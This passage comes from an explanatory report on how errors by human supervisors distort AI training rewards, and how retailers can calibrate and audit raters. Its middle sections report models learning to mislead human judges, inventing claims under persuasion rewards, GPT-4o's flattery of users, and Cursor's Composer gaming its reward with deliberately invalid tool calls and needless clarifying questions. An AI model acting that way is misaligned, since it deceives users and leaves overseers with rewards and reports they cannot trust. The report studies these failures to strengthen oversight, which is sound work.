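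Egashira and colleagues planted these faults themselves, and ordinary faults may be harder to exploit. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) studied programming tests that were naturally too lenient. In all three model families, the share of reward from wrongly accepted programs did not grow during training. But close to half of that reward went to programs with real bugs, mostly on a predictable set of tasks, a pattern that an overall average would have hidden.

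### What carries over to people

Gupta and Joshi largely left models of human preferences out of their review, so their percentages do not apply to human supervisors. The formula for J and the distinction between random and exploitable errors still apply, because neither depends on whether a person or a program gives the approval.

People might be harder for an AI agent to exploit than software because they are less consistent. In the arithmetic experiments, the agent did not learn to use a trigger that got wrong answers approved only half the time. But companies often train the agent on scores from a reward model, a program that predicts how people would score an action. If supervisors overrate quick refunds in most cases, the reward model may overrate them in every case, which would let the agent exploit the error reliably.

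J can also change during training. Gupta and Joshi cite a checker that caught 68% of wrong answers from a weak model but only 17% of those from a strong one. If the same happens with people, testing supervisors on an early version of the refund agent will overstate how well they judge a later version, whose mistakes are less obvious.

In an experiment separate from the one with swapped choices, Wu tested how wrong labels affect a reward model. Wu used 160,800 pairs of chatbot answers, each labeled with the answer a person preferred. Wu reversed a random share of the labels and trained two kinds of reward model on the result, one with 86 million parameters and one with 2 billion.

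Wu measured the signal by the reward margin, the average gap between the scores the model gave to preferred and rejected answers. The margin halved when 16.3% of labels were wrong for the smaller model and 32.6% for the larger one. Developers more often check pairwise accuracy, the share of pairs in which the model gives the preferred answer the higher score. For the smaller model, accuracy fell by only 0.9 percentage points with 10% of labels reversed, 2.5 points with 20% and 4.5 points with 30%.

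Random labelling errors shrink the gap between two answers' scores much sooner than they lower accuracy, because accuracy depends only on which answer scores higher. If one label in six is wrong at random, a model that fits the data well should never assign more than about an 83% probability to the label favouring a given answer, even when that answer is obviously better.

Wu then used the smaller reward models to pick the best of up to 64 answers to each of 200 prompts, and scored the picks with a model trained on the original labels. As the share of reversed labels rose, the picks' advantage over random answers shrank, and at 50% it disappeared. But the corrupted models gave their own picks higher scores when they had more answers to choose from. With half the labels reversed, a model's scores partly followed answer length.

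The effect also depended on which labels were wrong. Reversing the 30% of pairs with the clearest preferences left the signal largely intact, while reversing the 30% that were the closest calls nearly destroyed it. This is worrying because people are least consistent on close calls. But Wu reversed every label in the group, which is a systematic error, whereas a rater who was guessing would get about half of them right.

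Wu did not train a chatbot with the corrupted models. Im and Li (2025), in *How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?*, studied methods that train a language model directly on comparisons. They proved that, with clearly separated preferences and enough data, random reversals do little harm until they approach half of all labels. With less data or less distinct preferences, the limit is lower. The limit of one half matches the formula for J, which equals 1 - 2e when a share e of the labels is wrong in each direction and so reaches 0 when e is one half.

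Nobody knows exactly how many labels are wrong in real datasets. Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference*, used software to flag suspicious labels in several public datasets. It flagged 3.6% of the human labels in HelpSteer, 39% in HH-RLHF and 48% in SHP. A flagged label may reflect an unusual opinion rather than an error. Wu, who used HH-RLHF, estimated its error rate at 10% to 15%, based on 63% agreement between researchers and raters. But if both groups make mistakes independently and at the same rate, 63% agreement implies an error rate of about 24%.

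Pan and colleagues also argue that complex or ambiguous prompts cause more errors. If so, Wu's random reversals and the simple formula for J both leave out important variation between cases. Although an agent usually cannot choose its prompts, it can choose to give an answer that is hard to judge.

### Answers that win approval without being right

An agent can learn to exploit a supervisor's habits, such as trusting long answers, or to create a false impression in a particular case. If people approve wrong answers that sound convincing, training on their approval rewards the agent for giving such answers.

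In the best-known experiment on this, *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (reinforcement learning from human feedback), Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) trained one model to answer questions about long stories and another to write programs. They used automatic rewards designed to imitate human judgement, and ran two versions of the story task with different reward models. Then 35 people judged the answers, with three minutes for each, and 10 programming students judged the programs, with ten minutes for each.

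| Task | Rise in human approval | Wrong answers approved before training | Wrong answers approved after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stories, reward from general chatbot preferences | 9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Stories, reward made for the task | 6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Programming | 14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Correctness hardly improved in any of the three. The last two columns cover only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training. If the students rejected correct programs as often as before, the rise in wrongful approvals lowered their J by 0.18.

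The programming result shows how such an error can arise. People in a pilot study had checked each program with two or three simple tests of their own, so Wen and colleagues rewarded the model for passing the two easiest tests in the dataset. After training, the model's faulty programs often passed every test the students wrote. The programs were also harder to read, which made the students rely on those tests more.

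Later work has weakened this evidence considerably. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the code and found that it cut the stories short. In 86% to 88% of cases, the remaining text did not contain enough information to answer the question. The reward model received none of the story, so it could not check whether an answer was correct. Training could therefore improve little except how persuasively the model argued for its answers.

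Chandna and colleagues repeated the version with general chatbot preferences, using full stories and a newer model. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, and the reward no longer went up at the expense of correctness. When they went back to the shortened stories and kept their other changes, accuracy stayed close to guessing, but the model still did not exploit the reward. So the original result depended on other details of the setup as well as the missing text.

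They did not repeat the human part of the study, and for the programming task they found only that the software had also cut off about a third of the problems. They accept that training on human approval creates an incentive to mislead. The original experiment is therefore weak evidence of how often ordinary training makes people worse judges, but it does show that this can happen when a model is rewarded only for their approval.

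Two studies from October 2026 also had different results. *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (2026) rewarded models only for changing a simulated listener's beliefs. The models became more persuasive, but in one set of tests with stubborn listeners, they also went from inventing about one claim per game to more than six. This reward was a stronger incentive to invent claims than ordinary approval is, because it did not depend on accuracy.

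*Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (2026) measured the attitudes of human participants instead. Training a model to imitate persuasive text made it modestly better at changing people's minds. Further training on preferences between answers produced no measurable additional gain in persuasiveness.

In the shopping study by Liang and colleagues, training on immediate ratings led to false claims, but customers could not check those claims before rating. Training on approval is less likely to produce persuasion when people can check an answer, or when a correct answer is the easiest way to get a high score.

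### Two products trained on users' reactions

The code editor Cursor trains its coding agent, Composer, on users' reactions to it. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, March 2026) describes the system. Cursor's software collects reactions to the current version, turns them into rewards and uses those to adjust the model. If the new version passes a set of automatic tests, Cursor releases it. The cycle takes about five hours, so the rewards nearly always apply to the version being trained rather than an older one.

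Cursor compared versions of its agent by giving them to different groups of users. With the trained version, the agent's edits stayed in users' code 2.28% more often, users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied replies, and the delay before a response fell 10.3%. The gains are real but small, and the first two measures are user reactions, close to what the training rewards.

Composer also learned to exploit two loopholes. One involved tool calls, the commands it sends to do things like read a file. Cursor at first discarded any case with an invalid tool call, so those cases never earned a negative reward. Composer then learned to send invalid tool calls on tasks it was likely to fail.

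If success earns 1 and failure earns -1, a task with a 30% chance of success has an average reward of 0.3 - 0.7 = -0.4. A case discarded because of a broken call adds nothing to training, which is better than -0.4. Cursor fixed this by counting broken calls as bad results.

In the other case, Composer learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because it could not lose points for code it had not written. This loophole is harder to recognise because questions are often the right response to a vague request. Cursor noticed the change through monitoring and altered the reward. Otherwise, the number of edits would have fallen steeply. A refund agent could similarly ask for one more photograph whenever a decision might earn a bad score.

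Composer could exploit either loophole without fooling anyone. Users may have judged its work well, but the loopholes were in the software that turned their reactions into rewards, so more users, or more careful ones, would not have closed them.

Jackson and colleagues argue that cheating is harder to get away with in a live product than in a simulation, because real users want their work done and will complain. Each attempt then acts as a bug report. This argument is convincing for a coding agent that stops writing code, since users notice quickly, but less so when users like the harmful behaviour.

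That happened at OpenAI in April 2025. On 25 April the company finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT, and began withdrawing it three days later. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a model that tried to please people by flattering them, confirming their doubts, feeding their anger and encouraging impulsive decisions.

The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, changed how the model used its memory of earlier conversations, and added newer data. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes had together weakened the main reward, which had been limiting the flattery. Because OpenAI released everything at once, its account does not show how much the ratings contributed. An earlier statement, OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributed the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback.

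Adding a reasonable signal can have this effect. In the refund example, suppose the retailer blends its supervisors' value scores with a customer rating that reflects only the immediate reward, which is 3 for a refund and -1 for a request for a receipt.

| Weight on customer ratings | Refund now | Ask for a receipt | Action with the higher score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2.0 | 6.0 | Ask |
| 40% | 2.4 | 3.2 | Ask |
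| 60% | 2.6 | 1.8 | Refund |

At 40%, the customer ratings only narrow the gap. Above 50%, the agent learns to refund every such claim, although neither the supervisors nor the customers have changed how they score.

OpenAI's standard evaluations of the update looked good before its release, and so did a trial with a small number of users. But that kind of trial relied on measures such as thumbs-up ratings, so it shared a weakness with the new reward. If people tend to give agreeable answers a thumbs-up, a more agreeable model scores higher on both.

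Some of OpenAI's expert testers had said the model's behaviour felt slightly off. The company had no test for sycophancy that could have confirmed this, and it released the model because users in the trial liked it. It later called this the wrong decision and said it would hold back future releases over such concerns, even if the metrics looked good.

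## Putting scores on a common scale

Some scoring errors come from how a person uses the scale, and a retailer can correct these with arithmetic. For example, one supervisor gives good decisions a 5, while another gives a 5 to poor ones. Calibration converts the scores so that each number means the same value whoever gave it.

### From a raw score to a value

The retailer first has to decide what the scores should estimate. Suppose it chooses an action's advantage over the average performance of the original refund agent, which refunds half of these claims. It has to specify the agent's version because advantages change as the agent improves.

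The retailer also has to decide whose judgement counts as correct. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) distinguishes three roles for raters: extending the developer's judgement, supplying evidence about some fact, and deciding on their own authority. If raters extend the developer's judgement, managers can say what the right score was. If they supply evidence, the retailer can look for the facts. If they decide on their own authority, their judgement is the standard, so the retailer has nothing else to calibrate against.

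The next step is a rubric, which describes in words what points on the scale mean. *Correcting Human Labels for Rater Effects in AI Evaluation* (Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish, 2026) reproduces one that OpenAI's raters used to score summaries of news articles from 1 to 7. For accuracy, a 1 meant that the summary was completely wrong, and a 7 meant that it contained nothing incorrect or misleading. A summary with any detail that wasn't in the article, however small, could get at most a 5. A refund rubric could similarly limit the score for payments made without checking the order. It should also state what supervisors should assume about how many claims are false and whether the agent will read the receipt.

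Every rater then scores the same anchor cases, which are actions whose value the retailer already knows or has agreed on. The three actions on the kettle claim can serve as anchors:

| Anchor | Advantage | Rater A's score | Rater B's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse | -6 | 1 | 4 |
| Refund now | 0 | 4 | 5.5 |
| Ask for a receipt | +4 | 6 | 6.5 |

A straight line describes each rater. Rater A's score is 4 + 0.5 × advantage, and Rater B's is 5.5 + 0.25 × advantage. The first number reflects severity, since it is the score the rater gives an average action. The second is the spread, and B's scores spread half as far as A's. Turning the two equations round gives the conversions:

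advantage according to A = 2 × score - 8

advantage according to B = 4 × score - 22

If both raters give a new action a 5, its adjusted score is +2 for A and -2 for B. A considers the action better than the agent's average, and B considers it worse.

Real people's scores won't fall exactly on a line, so the retailer needs more than three anchors and must fit the closest line. Conversion also magnifies errors. If each rater's scores are typically off by half a point, the converted scores are off by 1 for A and 2 for B. Weighting each rater by the inverse of the squared error gives A four times B's weight. The combined estimate for the new action is then (4 × 2 - 2) / 5 = 1.2, whereas a plain average would be 0.

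Severity can drift over time, as *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) points out, so the last step is to check the conversion again later. Suppose Rater A scores similar anchors a month later as 2, 5 and 7. The conversion is now 2 × score - 10, so a 5 from A has gone from +2 to 0. A retailer that kept using the old conversion would overvalue A's new scores.

### Rater-severity models

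Anchors of known value are scarce, and supervisors usually score different claims. The many-facet Rasch model, which comes from educational testing, estimates the quality of the cases and the severity of the raters together. For two neighbouring scores, k - 1 and k, it assumes that

log(P(k) / P(k - 1)) = θ - δ - λ - τ

Here θ is the quality of the action, δ is how hard it is to score well on the criterion, λ is the rater's severity, and τ is the extra difficulty of that step up the scale. Suppose an action has a quality of 1, and δ and τ are both 0. A lenient rater with a severity of -1 picks the higher of the two scores 88% of the time, while a strict rater with a severity of +1 picks it 50% of the time.

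These quantities are hard to read, so the software can convert them back into ordinary points. *Towards Self-Referential Analytic Assessment* (2026) does this for language learners' essays using a "fair average", the score an essay would be expected to get from a rater of average severity.

The model needs raters whose cases overlap. If one team scores only weekday claims and another only weekend claims, the model cannot separate the weekend team's strictness from poorer handling of weekend claims. The standard version also makes two strong assumptions, that all raters are equally consistent and that each rater's severity stays the same from the first case to the last. The first assumption does not fit raters A and B well, because B's scores respond half as strongly to the same difference in quality. *Dynamic Extended Generalized Many-Facet Rasch Model* (Mignemi, Martinková and Paganin, 2026)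 aims to relax both assumptions. Its model lets raters differ in how strongly their scores respond to quality, lets that sensitivity change with practice or fatigue, and allows for the influence of the previous case on the next.

A flexible model can also remove real differences of opinion. *Moving Beyond Medical Exams* (2025) fits a separate offset and slope for each clinician who scored answers to mental health questions, but keeps the slope between 0.5 and 2 to preserve most of the differences between clinicians.

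Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish reanalysed scores that 15 raters gave to news summaries from 19 sources, including several AI models. The AI model with the highest raw average was T5. After they adjusted for differences between raters, two models trained with human feedback scored higher than both T5 and the summaries written by people. One of the two had been scored by unusually strict raters, including one who mostly used the middle of the scale.

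That new ranking is tentative, and the researchers call the work a proof of concept. They fitted the model separately for each source because they could not estimate a version that included the source as a factor, and differences between the separate fits may have affected the ranking. Many summaries also had only one rater.

High agreement among raters doesn't show that a rating scale works. Sachdeva and Boudol (2026), in *Rating the Raters*, had nine language models rate social media comments for signs of hate speech. On a question about violence, the models agreed closely (Krippendorff's alpha of 0.758), but the steps between the five possible answers were out of order, so the answers did not form a scale of steadily increasing severity. The Center for Assessment's *Understanding and Mitigating Rater Inaccuracies in Educational Assessment Scoring* also warns that agreement statistics cannot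 establish the amount or type of error in scores.

Comparisons can have grades too, such as "slightly better" and "significantly better". The developers of Llama 2 tried assigning these grades fixed margins of 0, 1, 2 and 3. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) instead learns from the data how large a reward difference each grade represents. On new comparisons, its models came within one grade of the rater's answer about 85% of the time. However, the cut-offs between grades are the same for all raters, so the method does not correct for a person who chooses "significantly better" every time.

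### Labels without known answers

Supervisors often give labels such as "fine" or "mistake" instead of graded scores. In *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, Dawid and Skene (1979) showed how to estimate each person's error rates from such labels without knowing the right answers. Their example was errors in patients' medical records.

The calculation starts with a guess, such as the majority label for each case, then alternates between two steps until the estimates barely change. The first step treats the current guesses as the truth and estimates how often each rater mistakes one label for another. The second uses those error rates to update the probability of each label for each case, which gives accurate raters more influence.

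Suppose 20% of the refund agent's decisions are mistakes. One careful supervisor flags 90% of mistakes and 5% of good decisions, while two others each flag 40% of mistakes and 10% of good decisions. The careful supervisor flags a refund and the other two call it fine:

mistake: 0.2 × 0.9 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.0648

fine: 0.8 × 0.05 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.0324

The probability that the refund was a mistake is 0.0648 / (0.0648 + 0.0324), or 67%, although most supervisors called it fine. *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (2026) applies the same approach to choices between AI answers, and summarises each rater by their average accuracy across the labels. With two labels, this average is (1 + J) / 2, so the careful supervisor gets 0.925 and the others get 0.65 each.

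Multiplying the probabilities assumes that the supervisors make their mistakes independently. If two of the three supervisors trust the agent's explanations, they will keep making the same mistakes, and the model may rate the careful third supervisor as unreliable for disagreeing with them. Having known answers for some cases reduces this risk. For its collection of labelled videos, *VGGSounder* (2025) fixed the labels of a trusted subset before running the calculation and used that subset for a first estimate of each person's errors.

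The model also has no term for difficulty, so a supervisor who gets the hardest claims may look careless. According to *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026), the alternative model GLAD gives every case a difficulty but assumes symmetrical errors. It therefore poorly fits supervisors who approve most bad actions and refuse few good ones.

A third assumption is that each case has one true label. If raters are right 80% of the time and split six to four, the model gives the majority label a probability of about 94%, as Advise would. That is reasonable if the four dissenting raters made mistakes, but not if they hold a different view. *Metric-Dependent Annotation Saturation for Learning from Label Distributions* (2026) found that on safety ratings of conversations, the model's labels diverged from the actual split among raters. The result does not show which was closer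 to the truth.

### Correcting many labels with a few clean ones

Error rates can depend on the case as well as the rater. People seldom misjudge an answer that ignores a plain instruction, but they often disagree about whether practical help is better than sympathy. *CleanRM* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) therefore estimates two error rates for every case, using a small sample of labels known to be correct.

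Let μ be the chance that a good answer gets a bad label and ν the chance that a bad answer gets a good one. If r is 1 for an approval and 0 for a refusal, the corrected label is

(r - ν) / (1 - μ - ν)

The denominator is J for that case. The supervisor who approves 86% of bad actions and refuses 3% of good ones has a J of 0.11, so an approval becomes 0.14 / 0.11 = 1.27 and a refusal becomes -0.86 / 0.11 = -7.8. Over many labels, good actions now average 1 and bad ones average 0, as they should, but the correction doesn't recover what the supervisor failed to notice. Each label is still either 1.27 or -7.8, so the retailer still needs a great many of them.

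A small neural network estimates the rates by adjusting them until the corrected labels resemble the clean ones on cases with similar text. Pan and colleagues prove that if the estimated rates are right, training on the corrected labels gives the same result on average as training on clean ones.

The tests of the method used three public datasets, with 5% of the training labels kept clean and some of the rest reversed. The reward model was scored on how much of the variation in clean test labels it explained. A score of 1 is perfect, and a negative score is worse than always guessing the average.

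| Method | HelpSteer | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | -0.187 | 0.383 | 0.652 |
| One error rate for all cases | 0.100 | 0.423 | 0.689 |
| Best rival method | 0.291 | 0.470 | 0.771 |
| CleanRM | 0.343 | 0.483 | 0.803 |

Several other methods had a smaller average absolute error, so CleanRM's lead depends partly on which measure is used. Training a language model on CleanRM's rewards instead of uncorrected ones also raised its score on HarmBench, a safety test, from 0.665 to 0.794.

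The researchers introduced the errors themselves, and "clean" meant the dataset's original label. A retailer would have to pay experts for its clean sample, and any mistake those experts shared would pass into the corrected labels.

### Asking raters how sure they are

A rater's confidence could help a retailer decide which scores need a second opinion, but only if the retailer can test it. "How likely is this customer to send a receipt, from 0 to 100%?" is a better question than "How sure are you about this score?" because nobody can check the answer to the latter. *ConfidenceBench* (2026), a test for AI models, asks for a probability with each answer and explains that a pure guess among four options should get 25. Human raters would probably benefit from a similar reference point.

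The Brier score of a forecast is (p - y)², where p is the stated probability and y is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A lower score is better. Suppose a supervisor believes there is a 70% chance of a receipt. The table shows the penalty the supervisor should expect for three possible reports, with the plain difference between p and y for comparison.

| Reported probability | Expected Brier score | Expected plain difference |
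|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 70% | 0.21 | 0.42 |
| 100% | 0.30 | 0.30 |

The Brier score is a proper scoring rule because a supervisor minimizes the expected penalty by reporting their probability honestly. If the penalty were the plain difference between the reported probability and the outcome, the supervisor would do best by claiming to be certain.

The Brier score also rewards knowledge. A supervisor who gives every customer 70%, and is right on average, scores 0.21. One who can tell customers apart, and correctly gives 95% to two-thirds of them and 20% to the rest, scores about 0.085.

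The test depends on an accurate record of what happened. *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (2026) gives the example of a correct answer that an automatic check marked wrong. One method had given the answer a confidence of 100% and another 72%. With the right label, their Brier scores are 0 and 0.08, so the first method ranks higher. The wrong label changes the scores to 1 and 0.52, which reverses the ranking. Similarly, a retailer that records every refund without a complaint as a success would penalise supervisors who were right to suspect fraud.

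When no fact can settle the matter, a rater can instead predict what share of people would prefer an action. *Judging with Confidence* (2025) trains automated raters this way and proves that a reward based on the Brier score is highest when they report the true share. These forecasts predict opinion, so they can be perfectly calibrated even when most people are wrong.

### Changing how people score

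A retailer can also try to change how people score. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tried to move people towards one of two preference models, partial return (the rewards visible in a path) or regret (how far the path's decisions fall short of the best ones). They taught everyone the same rewards and aimed to change how people used them.

| Intervention | People per group | Shift towards partial return | Shift towards regret |
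|---|---|---|---|
| Show each path's total reward or regret | 39 to 43 | Yes | Yes |
| Teach people to calculate it | 10 | Yes | Yes |
| Teach it in one game, then collect choices in another | 10 | Yes | No |
| Change the question | 9 | Small | Not significant |

In the last row, one group answered "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" and another answered "Which path reflects better decision-making?" The control group said which path they preferred.

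Showing people the figures is useful only as a demonstration, because a company that already knew the value of every action would not need raters. Training is more practical, although it can be tiring. People who had learned to calculate regret and then learned a second game reported more trouble concentrating than those who had learned partial return. The people trained in regret may also have had less room to change, since untrained people already leaned towards regret.

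The researchers then checked whether the software learned better behaviour from the new choices, and in most cases it did. The clearest exception was the group trained in partial return for a single game. They chose as taught, but the software learned worse policies from their choices than from those of untrained people. The researchers attribute this to the limited information in partial-return choices.

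Consistent scores are therefore useful only if people score by a rule that suits the task. A retailer could train supervisors to think through what happens after a refund or a request for a receipt, and test questions such as "Which action leaves the shop better off in a year?" The small effect of rewording suggests that changing the question won't be enough on its own.

### Help from an AI assistant

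AI assistance can make raters more accurate, depending on how it is used. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers et al., 2025), people checked facts in 1,918 sentences written by Google's Gemini models. An AI fact-checker was right 87.7% of the time and individual people 75.1%. But on the 280 sentences where the AI was least confident, it was right only 60.5% of the time, while a majority vote of people was right 71.3% of the time. Leaving those sentences to people and the rest to the AI raised overall accuracy to 89.3%.

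Jain and colleagues then showed different groups of raters different parts of the AI's work. On the 280 hard sentences, raters without help were right 69.3% of the time. Search results with quoted evidence raised this to 73.3%, the only significant improvement among nine kinds of assistance. Raters who also saw the AI's reasoning and verdict did better when the AI was right and worse when it was wrong, so they gained little overall.

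The combined system reached 91.3% when the human raters were given evidence. Part of that gain may come from practice, because these raters worked in a later round that was open to people who had taken part in earlier ones. In the final round, unaided raters had improved to 82.7% on the full set. Evidence no longer helped raters on the hard sentences, and seeing the AI's full reasoning, verdict and confidence made them less accurate.

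Results from 2026 are less encouraging. In the third web-agent study by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, a better interface barely raised accuracy and made people more confident in the wrong answers they accepted. The two studies used different tasks, but both suggest showing raters the evidence without verdicts or check marks. For example, a refund supervisor could see the order and the customer's past claims, but no recommendation.

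Supervisors who use the same assistant may repeat its mistakes, and a Dawid-Skene model would treat their agreement as a sign of accuracy.

### Checking for a stable opinion

Calibration assumes that a rater has a scale to convert. If Rater A gives the same anchor a 1 today and a 6 next week, no line will fit. Ghafouri and colleagues propose four checks to run before anyone combines scores. Applied to refunds, they look like this:

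| Check | What the retailer does | What a failure may mean |
|---|---|---|
| Time | Shows the same claim again weeks later | The supervisor has no real opinion |
| Wording | Describes the same claim in other words | The wording shapes the opinion |
| Order | Changes the order of the options | The supervisor picks the first acceptable one |
| Related cases | Shows several claims that raise the same issue | The supervisor has no settled view of the issue |

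The remedy depends on the cause. Ghafouri and colleagues would exclude or give less weight to answers that don't reflect an opinion, rewrite questions whose wording drives the answer, and fix the task or screen the raters if people misunderstood it. A company could limit the cost by repeating only a small share of its cases.

Screening raters in advance is unlikely to replace these checks, because raters' demographics, politics and psychological traits explained little of their inconsistency in the PluriHarms data. Ghafouri and colleagues also don't know whether removing inconsistent answers produces better reward models.

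All four checks would miss people who interpret a criterion differently from other raters but do so consistently. To find them, Ghafouri and colleagues suggest interviewing raters about how they understand the criteria, or testing whether different groups use the same question differently.

### Disagreements that remain after calibration

After conversion, Raters A and B still differ by 4 points on the new action. Their typical errors of 1 and 2 points would ordinarily produce a gap of about 2.2, so the retailer should first have them score the action again. If the gap remains, they probably disagree about the action itself. The retailer could use fraud records to settle a dispute about how common false claims are, but if the raters want different refund policies, someone with the authority to set the policy has to choose.

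Rescaling can make such a disagreement harder to see. Adding a constant to the strictest psychiatrist's scores for clarity about AI limits would bring them closer to the others', but the psychiatrists would still disagree about whether a chatbot must remind people that it is an AI.

Calibration also cannot supply knowledge that no rater has. Suppose all the supervisors overrate quick refunds by 6 points, and the retailer asks its most experienced supervisors to set the anchor values. The anchors will contain the same error, every rater's line will fit well, and the agent will learn to refund too often. Severity models and Dawid-Skene would not detect the error either, because without outside answers they only compare raters with one another. Anchors based on real results could reveal it, but only for actions that somebody has tried. If every supervisor underrates an untried option, such as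 sending a spare part without proof, converting their scores will not reveal the mistake.

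## Checking scores against known answers and outcomes

Supervisors can share a scale and still be wrong. To check for errors, the retailer has to compare their scores with something the supervisors could not see when scoring: their own earlier score, a known answer, another person's judgement, what happened afterwards, or a rerun of the same case with a different action. The methods later in this list generally provide better evidence of whether a decision was good, but they take more time and preparation.

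### Hidden repeats and planted cases

A hidden repeat is a case that supervisors have already scored and are shown again without warning. *Recovery Potential in Patients After Cardiac Arrest* (Elmer, Coppler and colleagues, 2025) reports a study of 1,431 patients who died in hospital after a cardiac arrest, most of them after doctors withdrew life support. Thirty-eight experts estimated each patient's chance of waking up and leaving hospital if treatment had continued. At least a year later, the researchers gave the same experts 34 of the cases again as hidden repeats.

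Measuring one person's consistency takes many repeats. If a refund supervisor gives the same answer on 80% of repeats, 34 repeats would measure this rate only to within about 13 percentage points. Measuring it to within 5 points would take about 246. Even perfect consistency would not show that the supervisor's answers are correct.

A planted case has a known right answer, such as an invented claim with a forged receipt, and the retailer mixes it in with ordinary work. If p is the expected miss rate and m is the margin of error, the number of cases needed is

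n = 1.96² × p × (1 - p) / m²

With 1.96, the margin includes the true rate in about 95 of 100 such audits. For a 10% miss rate and a margin of 3 percentage points, n is 384.2, so the retailer needs 385 cases.

| Planted cases | Margin if the miss rate is 10% | Highest plausible miss rate if there are no misses |
|---|---|---|
| 35 | 10 points | 8% |
| 100 | 6 points | 3% |
| 300 | 3.4 points | 1% |
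| 385 | 3 points | 0.8% |
| 3,458 | 1 point | 0.09% |

The last column shows that a perfect result can be luck. Supervisors with a true miss rate of 1% would still catch all 300 planted cases about 5% of the time. A 1% miss rate may be acceptable for kettles but not for commands that could delete a company's records.

The table is also accurate only if the cases are independent. When 20 supervisors share 385 cases, the result describes the team, and the margin of error is too narrow if some supervisors are much worse than others. When Anthropic showed 1,053 testers one dangerous command each, it measured the group's detection rate to within about 2 points but learned almost nothing about any single tester.

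Airports have long used planted cases to test security officers. Software adds pictures of guns, knives and bombs to X-ray images of real bags and records whether the officer notices. In *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues (2025) analysed about 1.2 million of these tests, involving 728 officers at one European airport over four years. In the first half-year, a reliability of 0.7, enough for a first indication, required 93 planted images per officer. A reliability of 0.9, preferable when the result could affect someone's job, required 357. By the last half-year these numbers had risen to 189 and 728, because officers were finding more of the images and so differed less from one another.

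Officers who found more planted images also did better in 1,184 covert tests, in which people tried to carry real prohibited items through security. But officers found planted images more often than real items, perhaps because some images looked artificial. The planted images were useful for comparing officers but overstated how many real threats they would catch. Invented refund claims could have the same weakness if every forged receipt came from the same template. The airport data also lacked a usable count of false alarms. A retailer should plant valid claims as well as invalid ones, or a supervisor who refuses everything will get a perfect score.

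Planting too many bad cases changes how people work. In *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* (Al-Bazzaz, Janicijevic and Strand, 2024), radiologists read mammograms from 758 women, half of whom had been diagnosed with cancer within two years of the scan. They caught 81% of the cancers and cleared 67% of the healthy women. In the original screening, where cancer was rare, other radiologists had caught 61% and cleared 98%.

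On these figures J, which is 1 minus the sum of the two error rates, fell from 0.59 to 0.48. The radiologists in the study were more ready to suspect cancer but no better at telling patients who had it from those who didn't. The mix of cases may not explain the whole difference, since the radiologists also lacked the patients' earlier images. Still, a retailer that filled half an audit with false claims would probably overestimate how many its supervisors normally catch. The airport, by contrast, planted threats in only 2.9% of bags.

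### A blind second review

Planted cases contain only problems that somebody thought to invent. A second supervisor can review the agent's real decisions, which may include mistakes nobody expected. This review is blind if the second supervisor cannot see the first supervisor's score. The retailer should choose the cases at random and include approvals, because customers don't complain when their false claims are approved.

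Two blind reviews can also help estimate how many mistakes both supervisors missed. Suppose they check the same 1,000 refunds. The first finds 20 mistakes, the second finds 25, and 10 are on both lists. The second supervisor therefore caught half of the first's 20. If the two work independently, the second supervisor's 25 are about half of all the mistakes, so there are about 50 in total. Together they found 35, so both missed about 15. If they tend to miss the same mistakes, the true number is higher.

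A second opinion can be wrong, even after discussion. In the original screening of the 758 women, two radiologists read each mammogram, and a discussion followed if either suspected cancer. The figures from Al-Bazzaz and colleagues imply that these discussions cleared 20 women whom at least one radiologist had flagged, and 9 of the 20 had cancer. That share would be much lower in ordinary screening, since the researchers selected half the women because they had cancer.

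Reviewers may also disagree about questions that no later fact can settle. Elmer and colleagues had three or four experts judge each patient independently after seeing the same presentation. The experts disagreed in 686 of the 1,431 cases about whether the chance of recovery had been at least 1%.

### Waiting for the real outcome

Breast cancer screening shows what auditing against outcomes can achieve when they eventually appear. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reported the main results of a Swedish trial that randomly assigned 105,934 women to one of two procedures. In the standard procedure, two radiologists read each mammogram. In the other, AI software decided whether one or two radiologists should read it and helped them detect suspicious areas.

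*Augmentation or erosion?* (2026), a review of AI in medicine, describes an early analysis of the first 80,033 women. With AI support, radiologists found 6.1 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.1 without it. The false-positive rate was 1.5% in both groups. But these figures could not show how many cancers the radiologists had missed.

To count those, the researchers had to wait for interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between two screenings or within two years of a woman's last scheduled one. There were 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI support and 1.76 without. That is about 82 and 93 women, based on the group sizes in The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening*.

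The rate with AI support was 12% lower, but the plausible range was from 35% lower to 18% higher. The researchers had decided in advance to accept the AI procedure if they could rule out a rate more than 20% higher, and the result met that standard. The AI procedure also caught 80.5% of all cancers, compared with 73.8% without AI support, and both procedures correctly cleared 98.5% of women without cancer.

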